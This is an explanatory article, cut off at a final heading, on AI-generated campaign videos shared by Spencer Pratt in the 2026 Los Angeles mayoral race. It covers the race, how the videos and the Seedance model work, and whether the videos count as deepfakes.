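# AI-Generated Videos of Spencer Pratt in the 2026 Los Angeles Mayoral Race

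## The 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race

Los Angeles, a city of nearly four million people, elected its mayor in 2026 in two rounds, on June 2 and November 3. Fourteen candidates ran in the first round, but three got most of the attention: Karen Bass, the incumbent; Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council; and Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who had never held office. In May, Pratt's supporters posted videos they had made with artificial intelligence (AI). One showed him as Batman and another as Luke Skywalker, with Bass as a villain in both. Pratt shared the videos with his followers, and millions of people watched them. Some critics called them deepfakes, a term for AI-made imitations of real people, and objected that they weren't labeled as AI-generated. Admirers considered them clever political advertising. Pratt finished third in June, which ended his campaign, and Raman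 beat Bass in November.

### The candidates

Bass, a Democrat who had served in Congress, was elected mayor in November 2022, beating the real estate developer Rick Caruso by 54.8 percent to 45.2. She was the first Black woman to hold the office. She had no serious challenger for her first two years. Ballotpedia's *LA Mayor Karen Bass to face Nithya Raman* quotes Julia Wick and David Zahniser of the Los Angeles Times, who wrote that this changed after a wildfire destroyed much of the Pacific Palisades district and the city slid into a financial crisis, with a budget gap of nearly $1 billion. Four days before the primary, Bass admitted that her term had been hard, telling the Associated Press, "I haven't always got it right" (Blood, 2026, *Devastating wildfire and homelessness loom over Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass' bid*). She still had the support of most of the Democratic establishment,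 including former vice president Kamala Harris and California governor Gavin Newsom, and of most of the city's powerful labor unions. Harris and Newsom both appear as characters in the Batman video.

Raman is an urban planner who won her council seat in 2020 with the support of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), a socialist organization whose members often run as Democrats. She is a Democrat and had endorsed Bass for a second term before entering the race in February 2026, hours before the filing deadline. She ran to Bass's left, promising faster housing construction, better-paved streets and the return of entertainment jobs. But she spoke of "significant alignment" with the mayor, and argued that city services would stop working unless Los Angeles changed how it did things. The local DSA chapter endorsed nobody in the primary and backed her only in September.

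Pratt, who was 42 at the time of the race, became famous in 2007 on *The Hills*, an MTV series about young women in Southern California. He was the boyfriend who came between one of them, Heidi Montag, and her roommate. He later married Montag, and each has more than a million followers on social media. According to *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran* (Cooper, 2026), he cited a 2013 political science degree from the University of Southern California as a qualification for running a large city. He is a registered Republican and ran to the right of Bass, mostly on public safety.

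Pratt's campaign put much of its effort into the internet, and the AI videos were only part of that. Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'* (2026) describes an "army" of freelance "clippers" whom the campaign used to make short excerpts from ordinary footage of Pratt attacking the city's leaders. According to the campaign, the AI-generated Batman and Star Wars videos came from outside it.

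### The Palisades fire and homelessness

The Palisades fire, the most destructive in Los Angeles history, broke out on January 7, 2025. It killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes, including Pratt's. Bass was in Ghana with a presidential delegation when it started, and her absence did her lasting political damage. Critics later accused her administration of watering down the fire department's report on the response, which she denies. Mediaite's *CNN Anchor Confronts Mayor Over Deadly Disaster* recounts a 2025 CNN interview in which Bass, asked whether she bore any responsibility, said "the buck stops with me" and then turned to the failings of her former fire chief, Kristin Crowley.

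Pratt centered his campaign on the fire. In an advertisement from late April, he stands in the pleasant neighborhoods where Bass and Raman live, and then beside the Airstream trailer on his own flattened lot. "They let my home burn down," he says. Many residents agreed that the city had prepared and responded badly, and Bass accepted some of the blame. Pratt sometimes went further, and Michigan Public reports that he spread false accounts of what California lawmakers had done about the fire. Bass told Fox News that he was exploiting the grief of people in the Palisades and enjoying being famous again.

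Homelessness was the other large issue, and an awkward one for Mayor Bass, who had won in 2022 on a promise to deal with it. Fewer people were living on the streets by 2026, but many encampments remained, and Pratt's campaign relied heavily on pictures of them and of open drug use. He proposed to eliminate the encampments and open criminal investigations of the nonprofits that serve homeless people. At the May debate he said of people living on the streets, "These people do not want a bed. They want fentanyl or meth." He also warned of a "super meth" that does not exist. Raman put more weight on the housing shortage, though in the fall she and Bass agreed that the regional homelessness agency had failed and should be shut down.

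Both issues appear in the AI videos, which show the city burning and its leaders ignoring people who plead with them. Los Angeles voters would have recognized a particular fire and the argument about who was to blame for it, though a viewer from outside California might see only a generic dystopia.

### The electoral rules

All candidates for mayor of Los Angeles run in a top-two primary. A candidate who gets more than 50 percent of the vote wins outright; otherwise, the top two go to a runoff in November. The office is officially nonpartisan and parties do not nominate candidates, so a Republican has no guaranteed place in the runoff and two Democrats can face each other, as they did in 2026.

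It was much easier for Pratt to reach the November runoff than to win it. Fewer than 15 percent of the city's voters are registered Republicans, according to Blood, and the city last elected a Republican mayor in 1997. In a field of fourteen, second place might take only a quarter of the vote or a little more, which Pratt could reach with Republicans and some angry independents and Democrats. In November he would need a majority, and the Democratic strategist Michael Trujillo told Cooper, "They're going to run into a big math problem."

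That arithmetic gave some of Bass's allies a reason to want Pratt in the runoff. Cooper reported that a group of unions was paying for ads that attacked Pratt in terms that seemed likely to make Republicans like him more. The unions may have thought Bass could beat him more easily in November than a challenger from the left. If that was the plan, it failed, because Bass faced the challenger from the left and lost to her. The ads also make it harder to credit the AI videos alone for Pratt's rise in May, since his fans were not the only people drawing attention to him.

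Donald Trump's support was a mixed blessing for the same reason. He had won just 32 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County in 2024. On May 20 he said that he would "like to see [Pratt] do well". Schneid (2026), in *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign*, calls this an endorsement, while Blood calls it a nod of approval, "if not an outright endorsement". Blood's description fits Trump's words better, and Ballotpedia also lists the remark separately from the endorsements by Senator Rick Scott of Florida and Trump's envoy Richard Grenell.

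California officials continue counting mailed and dropped-off ballots for days after the polls close, and the late ballots can favor different candidates from the early ones. Pratt was second on election night and at one point led Raman by six percentage points, according to CBS News' *Nithya Raman defeats Spencer Pratt to face Karen Bass*. She overtook him over the following weekend. Trump alleged fraud but offered no evidence. The county registrar's office said that Pratt had gained votes in every update of the count.

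### Basic terms

In an AI-generated video, a model produces the pictures and sound from text, images or clips, with little or no filming. The Batman video fits this definition, but Pratt's advertisement at the trailer does not, because he stood in front of a camera.

People in this dispute did not agree on what "deepfake" means. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of actresses swapped in. It combines "deep learning", the technique behind the swap, with "fake". In its broad sense, a deepfake is any AI-made media that realistically imitates a real person's face or voice. Some writers add that the imitation must be meant to deceive, or at least be likely to. Under the broad definition, a clip of the mayor in the Joker's makeup is a deepfake if the face and voice are realistic enough. Under the narrower one, it also matters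 whether the maker wanted viewers to think the scene really happened, or whether some of them probably would.

Mike Murphy, a Republican political consultant quoted in the online publication Public, called the Pratt videos "100% deep fakes". Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) said instead that they "operated more like memes than deepfakes". Part of this disagreement is over what the word "deepfake" means.

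A label is a notice on or beside a video stating that AI made or altered it. Laws often call it a disclaimer or a disclosure. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, reports that more than 30 American states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly requiring a label. A label identifies where the pictures came from but doesn't show whether the message is fair or accurate, and an advertisement filmed without AI can be just as misleading.

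Pratt reposted supporters' videos, which shared them with an audience of more than a million on X alone. A person can repost a video without having made it, paid for it or known that it was coming.

### Timeline

- January 7, 2026: Pratt announced his candidacy at a rally on the first anniversary of the Palisades fire.
- May 5: The filmmaker Charles Curran posted the Batman video. Pratt reposted it, and his campaign said that it had not commissioned it, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*.
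- May 6: Bass, Pratt and Raman met in a televised debate, where Pratt called himself "the adult in the room".
- May 13: Bass told CNN that Pratt's social media was "taking on a violent turn", as Washington Examiner's *Karen Bass fires back at Spencer Pratt's 'violent' AI campaign ads* (2026) reported.
- Mid-May: Murphy criticized the videos as deepfakes without a disclaimer.
- May 20: Trump made his remark in favor of Pratt. On CNN the same day Pratt laughed off Bass's worry about violence, an interview that Mediaite's *Spencer Pratt Mocks LA Mayor's Concern Over His 'Violent' AI Vids* describes.
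- By May 21: The Star Wars video, with Pratt as Luke Skywalker and Bass as Darth Vader, was in circulation and Pratt had shared it.
- June 2: Bass came first in the primary without a majority. Raman secured the other place in the runoff six days later.
- June 12: Pratt conceded in an online video in which he declared "war" on his opponents, as reported in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'It's war'* (2026).
- November 3: Raman won the runoff. Bass conceded two days later, and *Raman Wins LA Mayor's Race; Bass Concedes, Promises Smooth Transition* (2026) notes that no challenger had beaten a sitting mayor of Los Angeles since 2005. Raman, who is of Indian descent, is also the city's first South Asian mayor, according to Stoltze (2026), in *Raman defeats Bass in race for LA mayor*.

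## What the videos showed and how they were made

### The Batman video

Los Angeles filmmaker Charles "Charlie" Curran posted the 99-second Batman video, titled "LA Is Worth Saving", on X on May 5. In it, the Hollywood sign is on fire, and armed guards labeled "DSA" protect a palace where California's leading Democrats live like the French court before the Revolution. Newsom eats cake, and Harris drinks vodka from the bottle. Bass sits on a throne holding a gavel, with the Joker's white face and smeared red mouth.

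Ordinary citizens plead before this court. Sanchez (2026), in *What Spencer Pratt's AI Videos Tell Us About Future of Election Campaigns*, describes a mother on her hands and knees who begs Bass to clear drug users off the streets, and a man who lost his house in a wildfire and wants to rebuild. TheWrap traced the staging to *The Dark Knight Rises*, a 2012 film in which a mob puts the rich of Gotham City on trial. Curran reversed the roles, so the powerful judge everyone else.

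None of the politicians ever spoke the lines they have in the video. Newsom answers a plea about homeless people near schools with a crude joke about free surgery for transgender migrants. Raman is a puppet, and the dark-robed figure pulling her strings wears the letters "DSA". Her line, "let's move the drug addicts closer", caricatures her real vote against an ordinance to keep homeless encampments at least 500 feet from schools. She defended the vote haltingly at the debate the next day, and *What Spencer Pratt's rise can teach both parties about AI-age campaigning* (Weigel, 2026) quotes her answer at length. The puppet strings have less basis in fact, since the local DSA chapter endorsed nobody in the primary. Harris announces that Bass has "already solved crime" and endorses her. The real Harris had endorsed Bass the day before the video appeared.

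Then Pratt arrives in a Batman-style costume. A small boy with him throws a tomato at Bass, the crowd joins in, and a food fight breaks out to Calvin Harris's dance hit "Feel So Close". Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, is behind the DJ table. The radio report *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) includes Rubio's AI-generated voice telling Pratt, "You can do it." Bass and her allies flee the palace.

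*LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt reposts scathing AI-generated ad* (Ede-Osifo, 2026) reported that the video had 3.6 million views by May 6. Schneid reported on June 3 that it had more than 5 million views on X. If both counts cover the same posts, most of the views came within about a day. Some of the strongest praise came from people who could not vote in Los Angeles, such as former Florida governor Jeb Bush, who called it "maybe the best political ad of the year".

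### Curran's other videos

Curran's Star Wars video was circulating by May 18. Pratt, in a Jedi robe, rides a flying speeder bike through a burning Los Angeles. Newsom appears as Emperor Palpatine, the chief villain of the original films, and Bass as his servant, Darth Vader. Newsom scolds her for not burning the whole city down in her first term and tells her to "make sure you finish the job in your second." She replies that only "someone telling the truth" can stop them, and that the city is theirs as long as its people have no hope. The Los Angeles Times printed the exchange in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* (2026). Michigan Public also mentions lightsaber duels between Pratt and Bass.

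The Batman video portrays the city's leaders as vain and indifferent to what happens to the city. In the dialogue of the later Star Wars video, they burn it on purpose. That is a much more serious accusation than the one Pratt made in his own filmed advertisement, where he said, "They let my home burn down."

Curran also made a mock campaign advertisement for Bass, which Pratt reposted. An AI-generated Bass walks down a street while the city burns. In another scene, she talks about her accomplishments as she passes a homeless encampment, according to the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026). The joke is that the video looks like an ordinary political commercial, but the mayor doesn't notice what is around her. Meghan Daum, a former Los Angeles Times columnist who had endorsed Pratt, was uneasy about a supposed Bass advertisement that put words in the mouths of computer-generated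 politicians, probably this one.

Other Curran videos had fictional speakers. In "Pratt Summer", out by May 13, firefighters, police officers and mothers celebrate the city that Pratt has fixed. One says, "I'm allowed to arrest criminals now, with handcuffs and everything!" In another video, a mother tells her daughter a bedtime story about a monster named Bassura, who let drug addicts take over the parks and "hurt the puppies". By the end of May, Curran had also cast Bass as Thanos, the Marvel villain who wants to kill half of all living things.

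Bass told CNN about another scene, in which she and Newsom drown in a reservoir. NBC News Clone's *AI-generated pro-Spencer Pratt mayoral campaign videos point to a new political reality*, a reworded version of an NBC News article, includes her remark but does not identify the video.

### Videos by other supporters

"Bassura" is a pun on *basura*, the Spanish word for trash, and it didn't start with Curran. Ede-Osifo quotes an April 19 post in which Pratt called the mayor "Karen Basura". In early May, a group named Latinos for Spencer Pratt posted a video in which Pratt rolls Bass down the street in a dumpster to a Spanish version of the song "Take Out the Trash". The Los Angeles Times describes what seems to be the same video, an animation with cheering crowds along the route and the slogan "SPENCER, SACA LA BASSURA" ("Spencer, take out the trash").

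Another supporter parodied *Downfall*, a 2004 German film about Hitler's last days in his Berlin bunker, with Bass as Hitler. For years, people online have put new subtitles on the film's best-known scene, in which Hitler rages at his generals across a map table when he learns that the war is lost. The parody is almost certainly the video that Sanchez credits to a producer called TBC. In it, Bass sits in a bare map room with staff in gray uniforms and complains about what Pratt's AI videos have done to her campaign. At the end she concedes that "the race might be lost" but insists that she won't give up her office. Hitler says nearly the same in the film about the war and about leaving Berlin.

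Damilare Sonoiki, a former writer for *The Simpsons* and *black-ish*, made the pilates video as part of a series called "You Are Not Alone". Four women huddle after a pilates class and confess, one at a time, that they are voting for Pratt. The video is about the embarrassment of backing a Republican in a liberal city, and it makes this point without imitating a politician. By June 3 it had nearly 2 million views on X.

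Washington Monthly (2026) describes two later videos by Sonoiki. In one, from shortly before the primary, fictional voters give unflattering reasons for supporting Bass. A disheveled person wants to keep injecting drugs in public parks, and someone in a boardroom explains that more homeless people mean more donations for a nonprofit. On June 2, the day of the primary, Sonoiki released "An LA Carol", based on Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The first ghost shows Scrooge a clean Los Angeles from ten years earlier, and the others show him a city in ruins.

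### The attack ad Pratt posted on himself

On May 13 Pratt posted an AI-generated video on X that looked like an attack ad against him from the Bass campaign. "Karen Bass got FOMO [fear of missing out]," he wrote. "These AI attack ads are crazy desperate." The speakers in the video condemn him for wanting to change things that almost any viewer would want changed. The Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt trolls Karen Bass with fake attack ad* (2026) describes a scene in which two men chase a mother jogging through a park with her baby. The Daily Wire's *Spencer Pratt Hijacks Karen Bass Campaign With Savage AI Twist* reports that residents complain about "dangerous Spencer Pratt" and what he will do to their way of life. A man holding a crying girl's hand stands in front of burning houses and asks, "Why would you vote for change when everything is fine?"

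The unions' backhanded ads against Pratt had recently used a similar format. Unlike the other videos, this one appears to have come from Pratt's campaign. Washington Monthly judged that the campaign had produced it, and NBC News Clone calls it Pratt's "own". The video carried no notice that AI had made it. Pratt added one in a reply underneath, but anyone who saw only the video, or a copy on another account, would have missed it.

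### Charlie Curran and Menace Studio

Curran worked as a director before he started using AI. Mugglehead, a minor news site, credits him with *See Know Evil*, a 2018 documentary about the fashion photographer Davide Sorrenti, and with commercial work for Nike, Google, Marc Jacobs and Tommy Hilfiger. He founded Menace Studio, a production company in Los Angeles.

He began posting short AI films on X in January 2026. By the time Pirate Wires (2026) profiled him on April 27, about a week before the Batman video, his films had drawn tens of millions of views and earned him some money from X. His best-known film at that point ran just over a minute and used Lego figures as soldiers to depict the American military's rescue of a pilot from the mountains of Iran. It went viral two days after the rescue. He had also made a spoof horror film that caught the attention of Elon Musk, X's owner.

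Curran seems to have made the Batman video just as fast. He posted it on May 5, and Weigel wrote on May 13 that Curran had started on Pratt videos nine days earlier, which would be May 4. Harris's line fits that date, because she endorsed Bass on May 4. Curran could have added her to a film that was otherwise finished, so this doesn't prove that he made the whole film in a day or two, but it is plausible. Speed seems to be much of what he likes about AI. Weigel reports that he calls it his "Roger Corman dream", after the producer famous for shooting cheap films in days.

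Much less is public about his method. According to TheWrap, he told The Free Press that he uses Seedance, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He was talking about his work in general, and the reports on the Pratt videos don't give the version he used, his prompts or the number of clips he threw away. He may have used other tools. His representative declined an interview request from the Southern California News Group.

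### How Seedance produces a clip

ByteDance's newest announced version by then was Seedance 2.0, launched in February. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), a user can give it written instructions and up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. It produces a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that American users could use it through CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app.

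ByteDance has published more detail about the preceding model, a diffusion transformer, in the technical report *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). In diffusion training, engineers add random noise to real videos, and the model learns to estimate what they added. To make a new clip, it starts with only noise and removes a little at a time until a moving picture is left. The user's instructions, converted into numbers, steer every step, so the same starting noise can become a woman on a throne or a man on a speeder bike. The transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots, relates each part of the clip to the others, including those in earlier and later frames, which helps keep a face or costume the same as it moves.

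The model generates video and sound at the same time. It has one branch for pictures and one for audio, which exchange information through a module between them. As the model removes noise, the shape of a mouth and the syllable it is speaking develop together. Earlier methods often produced a silent clip first and fitted a voice to it afterward, which made mismatches more likely.

The user can imitate a particular person's voice by supplying a recording of it as one of the audio references. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the newer model, rates it well at reproducing a subject's appearance and voice from reference material. Supplying a recording of Newsom is probably the simplest way to make an imitation of him sound right, though Curran could also have made the voices with a separate program.

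After the main training, ByteDance's engineers tuned Seedance 1.5 pro on selected high-quality videos, then used scores from reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a clip. They also trained it to produce a clip in far fewer steps, which, together with other optimizations, made it more than ten times faster. The speed matters to filmmakers because the first attempt at a shot is often not good enough. In ByteDance's own tests of Seedance 2.0, reviewers used a five-point scale to score clips made from written prompts. About 85 percent of the clips got at least a 3 for following the prompt, but only 51 percent got a 4 or better.

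Seedance 2.0 still did better than its competitors. It scored 3.75 for motion quality, against 2.73 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 2.69 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. ByteDance chose the test and the judges, so the scores may be biased, but the model also ranked first in April on Arena, a public site where people compare two clips without knowing which model made them. According to the report, bodies still deform slightly at times, lips can fall out of sync when several people speak in a scene, and the model has trouble keeping several characters consistent at once. A director can avoid some of these problems by giving each speaker a separate shot.

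ByteDance's launch announcement also requires anyone using a real person's portrait as a reference to verify their identity or already have legal permission. The Batman video shows many real people, and it seems very unlikely that Bass gave permission. How Curran got the likenesses is not known. The rule covers portraits that a user uploads, but a model may be able to produce a famous face from a name or description alone. The company's controls had not kept famous faces out early in 2026, when a 15-second Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise on a rooftop caused an uproar in Hollywood. TheWrap also noticed that one of the pleading citizens in the Batman video looked "eerily similar" to the actor Hugh Jackman. Curran may have asked for that, or the model may have produced a face that was common in its training material.

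### From clips to a finished film

A 99-second film needs at least seven 15-second clips, and more if the director wants control over individual shots. Other filmmakers who work with AI have explained how they join clips, and Curran may well use a similar method.

Filmmakers who use AI tend to begin with a script. Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality* describes how Kévin Mendiboure, the director of *Catacombs*, writes a script and prepares props before he prompts a model. The next step is to settle what the characters look like. Kavan Cardoza, who makes a fantasy series with Seedance, photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered jacket and had AI turn the photographs into a stylized character. He then gave those images to Seedance to keep the character consistent between shots, according to the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI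 tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. If Curran works this way, he would have made one picture of Bass in Joker makeup and attached it to the prompt for every shot she is in.

The filmmaker then writes a prompt for each clip, describing the action, the camera movement and the dialogue. Seedance 2.0 can also follow a storyboard, put several shots in one clip and continue an existing clip. The filmmaker generates several versions of each clip, keeps the best, then trims the chosen clips and puts them in order. Jason Zada, who is directing a horror film with Seedance, rewrites his script each day depending on what the model produced.

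Music and other sound are usually added last. "Feel So Close" is a commercial recording from 2011, so Curran most likely added it in an ordinary editing program. CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* mentions visual effects as well as AI, which also suggests some manual work after the footage was generated.

Curran's costs are not public, but the price of Seedance gives a rough idea. The Miami Herald article cites $9 per minute of video with sound, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zada's estimate is higher, at $5 for 15 seconds in high definition, or $20 a minute. At those prices, one version of every shot in a 99-second film would cost between $15 and $33. A director who threw away nine clips out of ten would spend about $150 to $330, not counting the director's time.

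### The Airstream advertisement

Pratt's biggest success on X in this period was "They Not Like Us", the late-April advertisement with the Airstream trailer, which his campaign filmed with a camera. It had passed 14 million views by May 18. According to the Los Angeles Times, no AI video Pratt had shared on his account had reached as many. Some summaries of the campaign wrongly count the advertisement among the AI videos.

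Pratt contrasts the trailer with the mayor's official, city-owned mansion in Hancock Park and Raman's house in Silver Lake. "They don't have to live in the mess they've created," he says as he walks along a street lined with tents. In another of his advertisements, Bass says that he cares more about his own fame than about California, and the picture cuts to his mother seeing the trailer on the lot for the first time and calling it "better than just dirt".

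The footage was real, but it left the false impression that Pratt lived in the trailer. Weigel notes that Pratt told the celebrity news site TMZ he had never lived there. On May 18 he released another advertisement addressing reports about where he lived, according to Fox LA's *Spencer Pratt's viral AI campaign ads spark buzz*. By then TheWrap had described the Airstream as the place "where he now lives with his family".

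## Whether the videos were deepfakes

### Mike Murphy's three charges

Mike Murphy, the Republican consultant who called the videos "100% deep fakes", has made political advertisements for most of his career. He co-directs a politics center at the University of Southern California (USC) and, according to his USC Dornsife biography, handled strategy and advertising for more than 26 winning campaigns for governor or senator. Ignon's *Veteran campaign consultants Bob Shrum and Mike Murphy talk politics* lists John McCain, Mitt Romney and Arnold Schwarzenegger among his clients and describes him as a critic of Trump. Jeb Bush, another former client, thought the Batman video might be the best political ad of the year.

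Public printed Murphy's statement with several cuts and didn't mention where he made it. In that version, he grants that the videos are "catchy" and calls Pratt's campaign the most deepfake-driven he has ever seen. He then complains that the videos have no disclaimer and don't officially come from the campaign, and that he is "not sure who's paying for this stuff".

Murphy alleges that the videos are deepfakes, that they aren't labeled as AI-generated, and that nobody knows who paid for them. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, an ad with a disclaimer and a known sponsor can still show a politician doing something he never did. The complaints about disclaimers and money are largely matters of election law, but whether the videos are deepfakes depends first on how the word is defined.

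If Murphy meant that every video was a deepfake, his "100%" is wrong on any usual definition, because a deepfake has to imitate a real person and the speakers in Curran's "Pratt Summer" are fictional. Murphy's charge is more plausible for the videos that imitate Bass, Newsom, Raman and Harris.

### Two definitions

The broad definition of "deepfake", which can be called the likeness definition, covers any realistic AI imitation of a real person, even if it fools no one and the person doesn't mind. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) used the word this way when it wrote that Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, had "deepfaked" himself. Cuomo had released an ad that showed him operating a subway train, trading on the stock exchange and washing windows high above the ground. The magazine wrote that anyone who spends time online would immediately recognize the pictures as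 AI.

Under the deception definition, the imitation must also be likely to make viewers believe that something happened when it didn't. In FOX 11's *Spencer Pratt reposting AI-generated videos during LA mayoral race*, Matt Klink, a Republican consultant in Los Angeles, reserves "deepfakes" for ads that deceive voters, and he doesn't think the ones Pratt shared do. Penelope Tsernoglou, who co-sponsored Michigan's law on AI in campaigns, worried that fake content would trick voters about what a candidate had said or done. Michigan Public (2026) found that the state was getting over-the-top satire instead, such as a Senate candidate with added muscles.

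The official definition of a deepfake doesn't clearly include or exclude the videos. The Government Accountability Office, a research agency of Congress, defines deepfakes as hyper-realistic forgeries that depict real people doing or saying things they never did, according to a Washington Times video report (Gerbo, 2026). "Forgery" suggests an attempt to pass something off as genuine, but the rest of the definition would fit the scene of Newsom eating cake in a palace. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question either, since nearly six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they weren't sure what a deepfake was.

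On the likeness definition, the argument for Murphy's charge is short:

1. AI-made media is a deepfake if it realistically imitates a real person's face or voice.
2. The Batman video imitates several real politicians.
3. At least one of those imitations is realistic.

The Batman video is therefore a deepfake, unless one disputes its realism. Washington Monthly wrote that AI video "may look amazingly realistic, but it still looks fake", and both seem true here. The palace is obviously not Los Angeles City Hall, but the definition concerns the person, not the setting, and Newsom has his own face and an imitation of his own voice. Bass is a less certain case because the Joker's white paint covers her features, but one good imitation is enough to make the video a deepfake. The Star Wars video also qualifies because of its imitation of Newsom, who delivers his line as the Emperor with a tilt of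 the head and a smirk.

The deception definition gives the opposite answer:

1. AI-made media is a deepfake only if it realistically imitates a real person and is apt to make viewers believe that something happened when it didn't.
2. Viewers of the Batman video know that its scenes didn't happen.

So the Batman video is not a deepfake. This time the dispute is about the viewers.

### What viewers knew

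Karen North, a USC professor who specializes in social media, told the Miami Herald that viewers generally recognize the videos as exaggerated satire. She distinguished "AI-generated creative ads" from "deepfakes and misinformation". Mindy Romero, who founded the nonpartisan Center for Inclusive Democracy, joked to CBS News, "As far as we know, Spencer Pratt is not Batman." Klink said that anyone who didn't know the Batman and Luke Skywalker ads were AI-generated was "pretty clueless to begin with".

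None of the three cited a survey of people who had watched the videos, and Klink openly approved of them. But their case hardly needs a survey, because Batman and Darth Vader are among the most famous fictional characters in the world. A viewer doesn't have to study the lighting or count fingers to realize that the mayor wasn't really there. Bass didn't suggest that anyone had been fooled. She called the videos "absolutely 150% fiction" and worried about what they might provoke. Sanchez reports that she told CNN people in despair look for someone superhuman to save them, and added, "Those are fictional characters."

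North denied that the videos are deepfakes but also told Haskell (2026), in *LA mayor's race*, that choosing leaders by "which superhero we like the most is a dangerous direction."

Klink's position is less consistent than hers. He defended the videos in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, but he also ruled out AI ads that show "someone saying something that they didn't say". The Batman video breaks that rule whenever a politician speaks in it. Presumably Klink meant to rule out only fabricated speech that viewers might take for real. But then his rule is the same as the deception definition, and it gives no separate reason to excuse the videos.

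The more serious problem with North and Klink's argument is that people can know a scene never happened and still come away believing something false. In the Star Wars video, Newsom scolds Bass for failing to burn the whole city down in her first term. Some viewers who know the scene is fictional may still become a little more willing to believe that the city's leaders wanted the fire, or at least didn't mind it. The video circulated while Pratt was, as Michigan Public reported, spreading false accounts of the official response to the same fire. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that viewers who see a public figure do something bad "might still have negative emotions" about that person even when they know the ad is synthetic.

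The Batman video can mislead subtly because it mixes fact with invention. Harris did endorse Bass, and Raman did vote on encampments near schools, but Newsom's joke about migrants was made up. A viewer may know that the palace is imaginary without knowing which of these details are true.

This helps Murphy only in part. It shows that a fantasy can plant a false claim, and that "everyone knows it's Batman" is not a complete defense. It doesn't show that the fantasy is a deepfake, because the false belief isn't about the event on the screen. A newspaper cartoon of Bass holding a match would raise the same suspicion, and so would an actress in a rubber mask. If the deception definition were stretched to count "the mayor wanted the city to burn" as something false that viewers believe happened, the imitation of her face and voice would have nothing to do with the deception, and "deepfake" would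 mean little more than "smear."

### The mock Bass advertisement

Curran's imitation of a Bass commercial is the hardest of the Los Angeles cases because Bass wears no costume in it. She walks through a burning city, talking about her record. Under the likeness definition, this video is more clearly a deepfake than the Batman video, because no makeup hides her face and she acts as mayors do in commercials.

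Under the deception definition, whether the video is a deepfake depends on which false belief is at issue. A viewer might think that Bass really took that walk, but the flames make this hard to believe. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist at Cal State Long Beach, told the Miami Herald that the video was "over the top" and "shot like a satire". A viewer could more easily believe that Bass's own campaign had released the ad and misjudged it badly, since campaigns do release bad ads.

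Context therefore matters more for this video than for the Batman one. Few people who saw it on the account of a candidate who calls the mayor "Karen Basura" would believe for long that it was a Bass commercial. But ten seconds of the encampment scene, posted by a stranger and with no fire in the background, might pass for one. The whole video on Pratt's account is probably not a deepfake in the deception sense, but an excerpt could be, which is an awkward result of defining deepfakes by what viewers believe.

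The fake attack ad that Pratt posted against himself could deceive viewers about who made it, but it is not a deepfake under either definition. He presented it as the work of Bass's campaign, which could mislead anyone who missed the joke and the notice he added in a reply. Its speakers are invented residents, not imitations of real people.

### James Talarico

Campaigns elsewhere have used AI imitations of real politicians that show the difference between the two definitions more clearly. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, reciting his own past social media posts. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) explains that the posts were real but his reading of them was not.

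The committee used the same method on Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In the video, an AI version of Schumer spoke a quote he had given to Punchbowl News, with the words "AI GENERATED" in the bottom corner. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* takes its title from the consultant Reed Elman's name for the genre. Another consultant, Nicolas Magalhaes, granted that campaigns have always clipped and remixed their opponents' remarks, but said that in the older clips "they actually spoke those words".

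The Talarico video is a deepfake under the likeness definition. It also seems to be one under the deception definition, because a viewer could easily believe that he said these sentences to a camera, in that tone and with that expression. A defender of the video would answer that voters learned nothing false about what he had written.

The Batman video contains far more falsehood than the Talarico video, which uses real words. But if the deception definition is about events, only the Talarico video is a deepfake, because many people might believe the scene it shows, and nobody believes the Batman scene. That result is odd, though it seems right to reply that "deepfake" names one kind of falsehood and was never meant to measure how much of it there is. In that case, "it isn't a deepfake" is a weaker defense of the Pratt videos than it sounds, because a video can contain a lot of falsehood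 without being a deepfake.

Other groups kept making AI versions of Talarico. By mid-June, Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, had shown him in a dress singing an altered "Favorite Things" about transgender children. As with the Batman video, few viewers would mistake the performance for a real one. Then Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released a realistic ad in which an AI-generated Talarico delivers some of his most controversial remarks. The remarks were based on things Talarico had said, but Axios found that the ad changed some of the wording and left out some of the context.

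Paxton's ad seems to be just what the Republican strategist Tab Berg feared. Berg praised the Batman video to CBS News because it was "not trying to fool voters", and warned about operatives who change officials' words to change the meaning. A viewer of Paxton's ad could not tell the altered sentences from the accurate ones without looking up the originals.

### Thomas Massie

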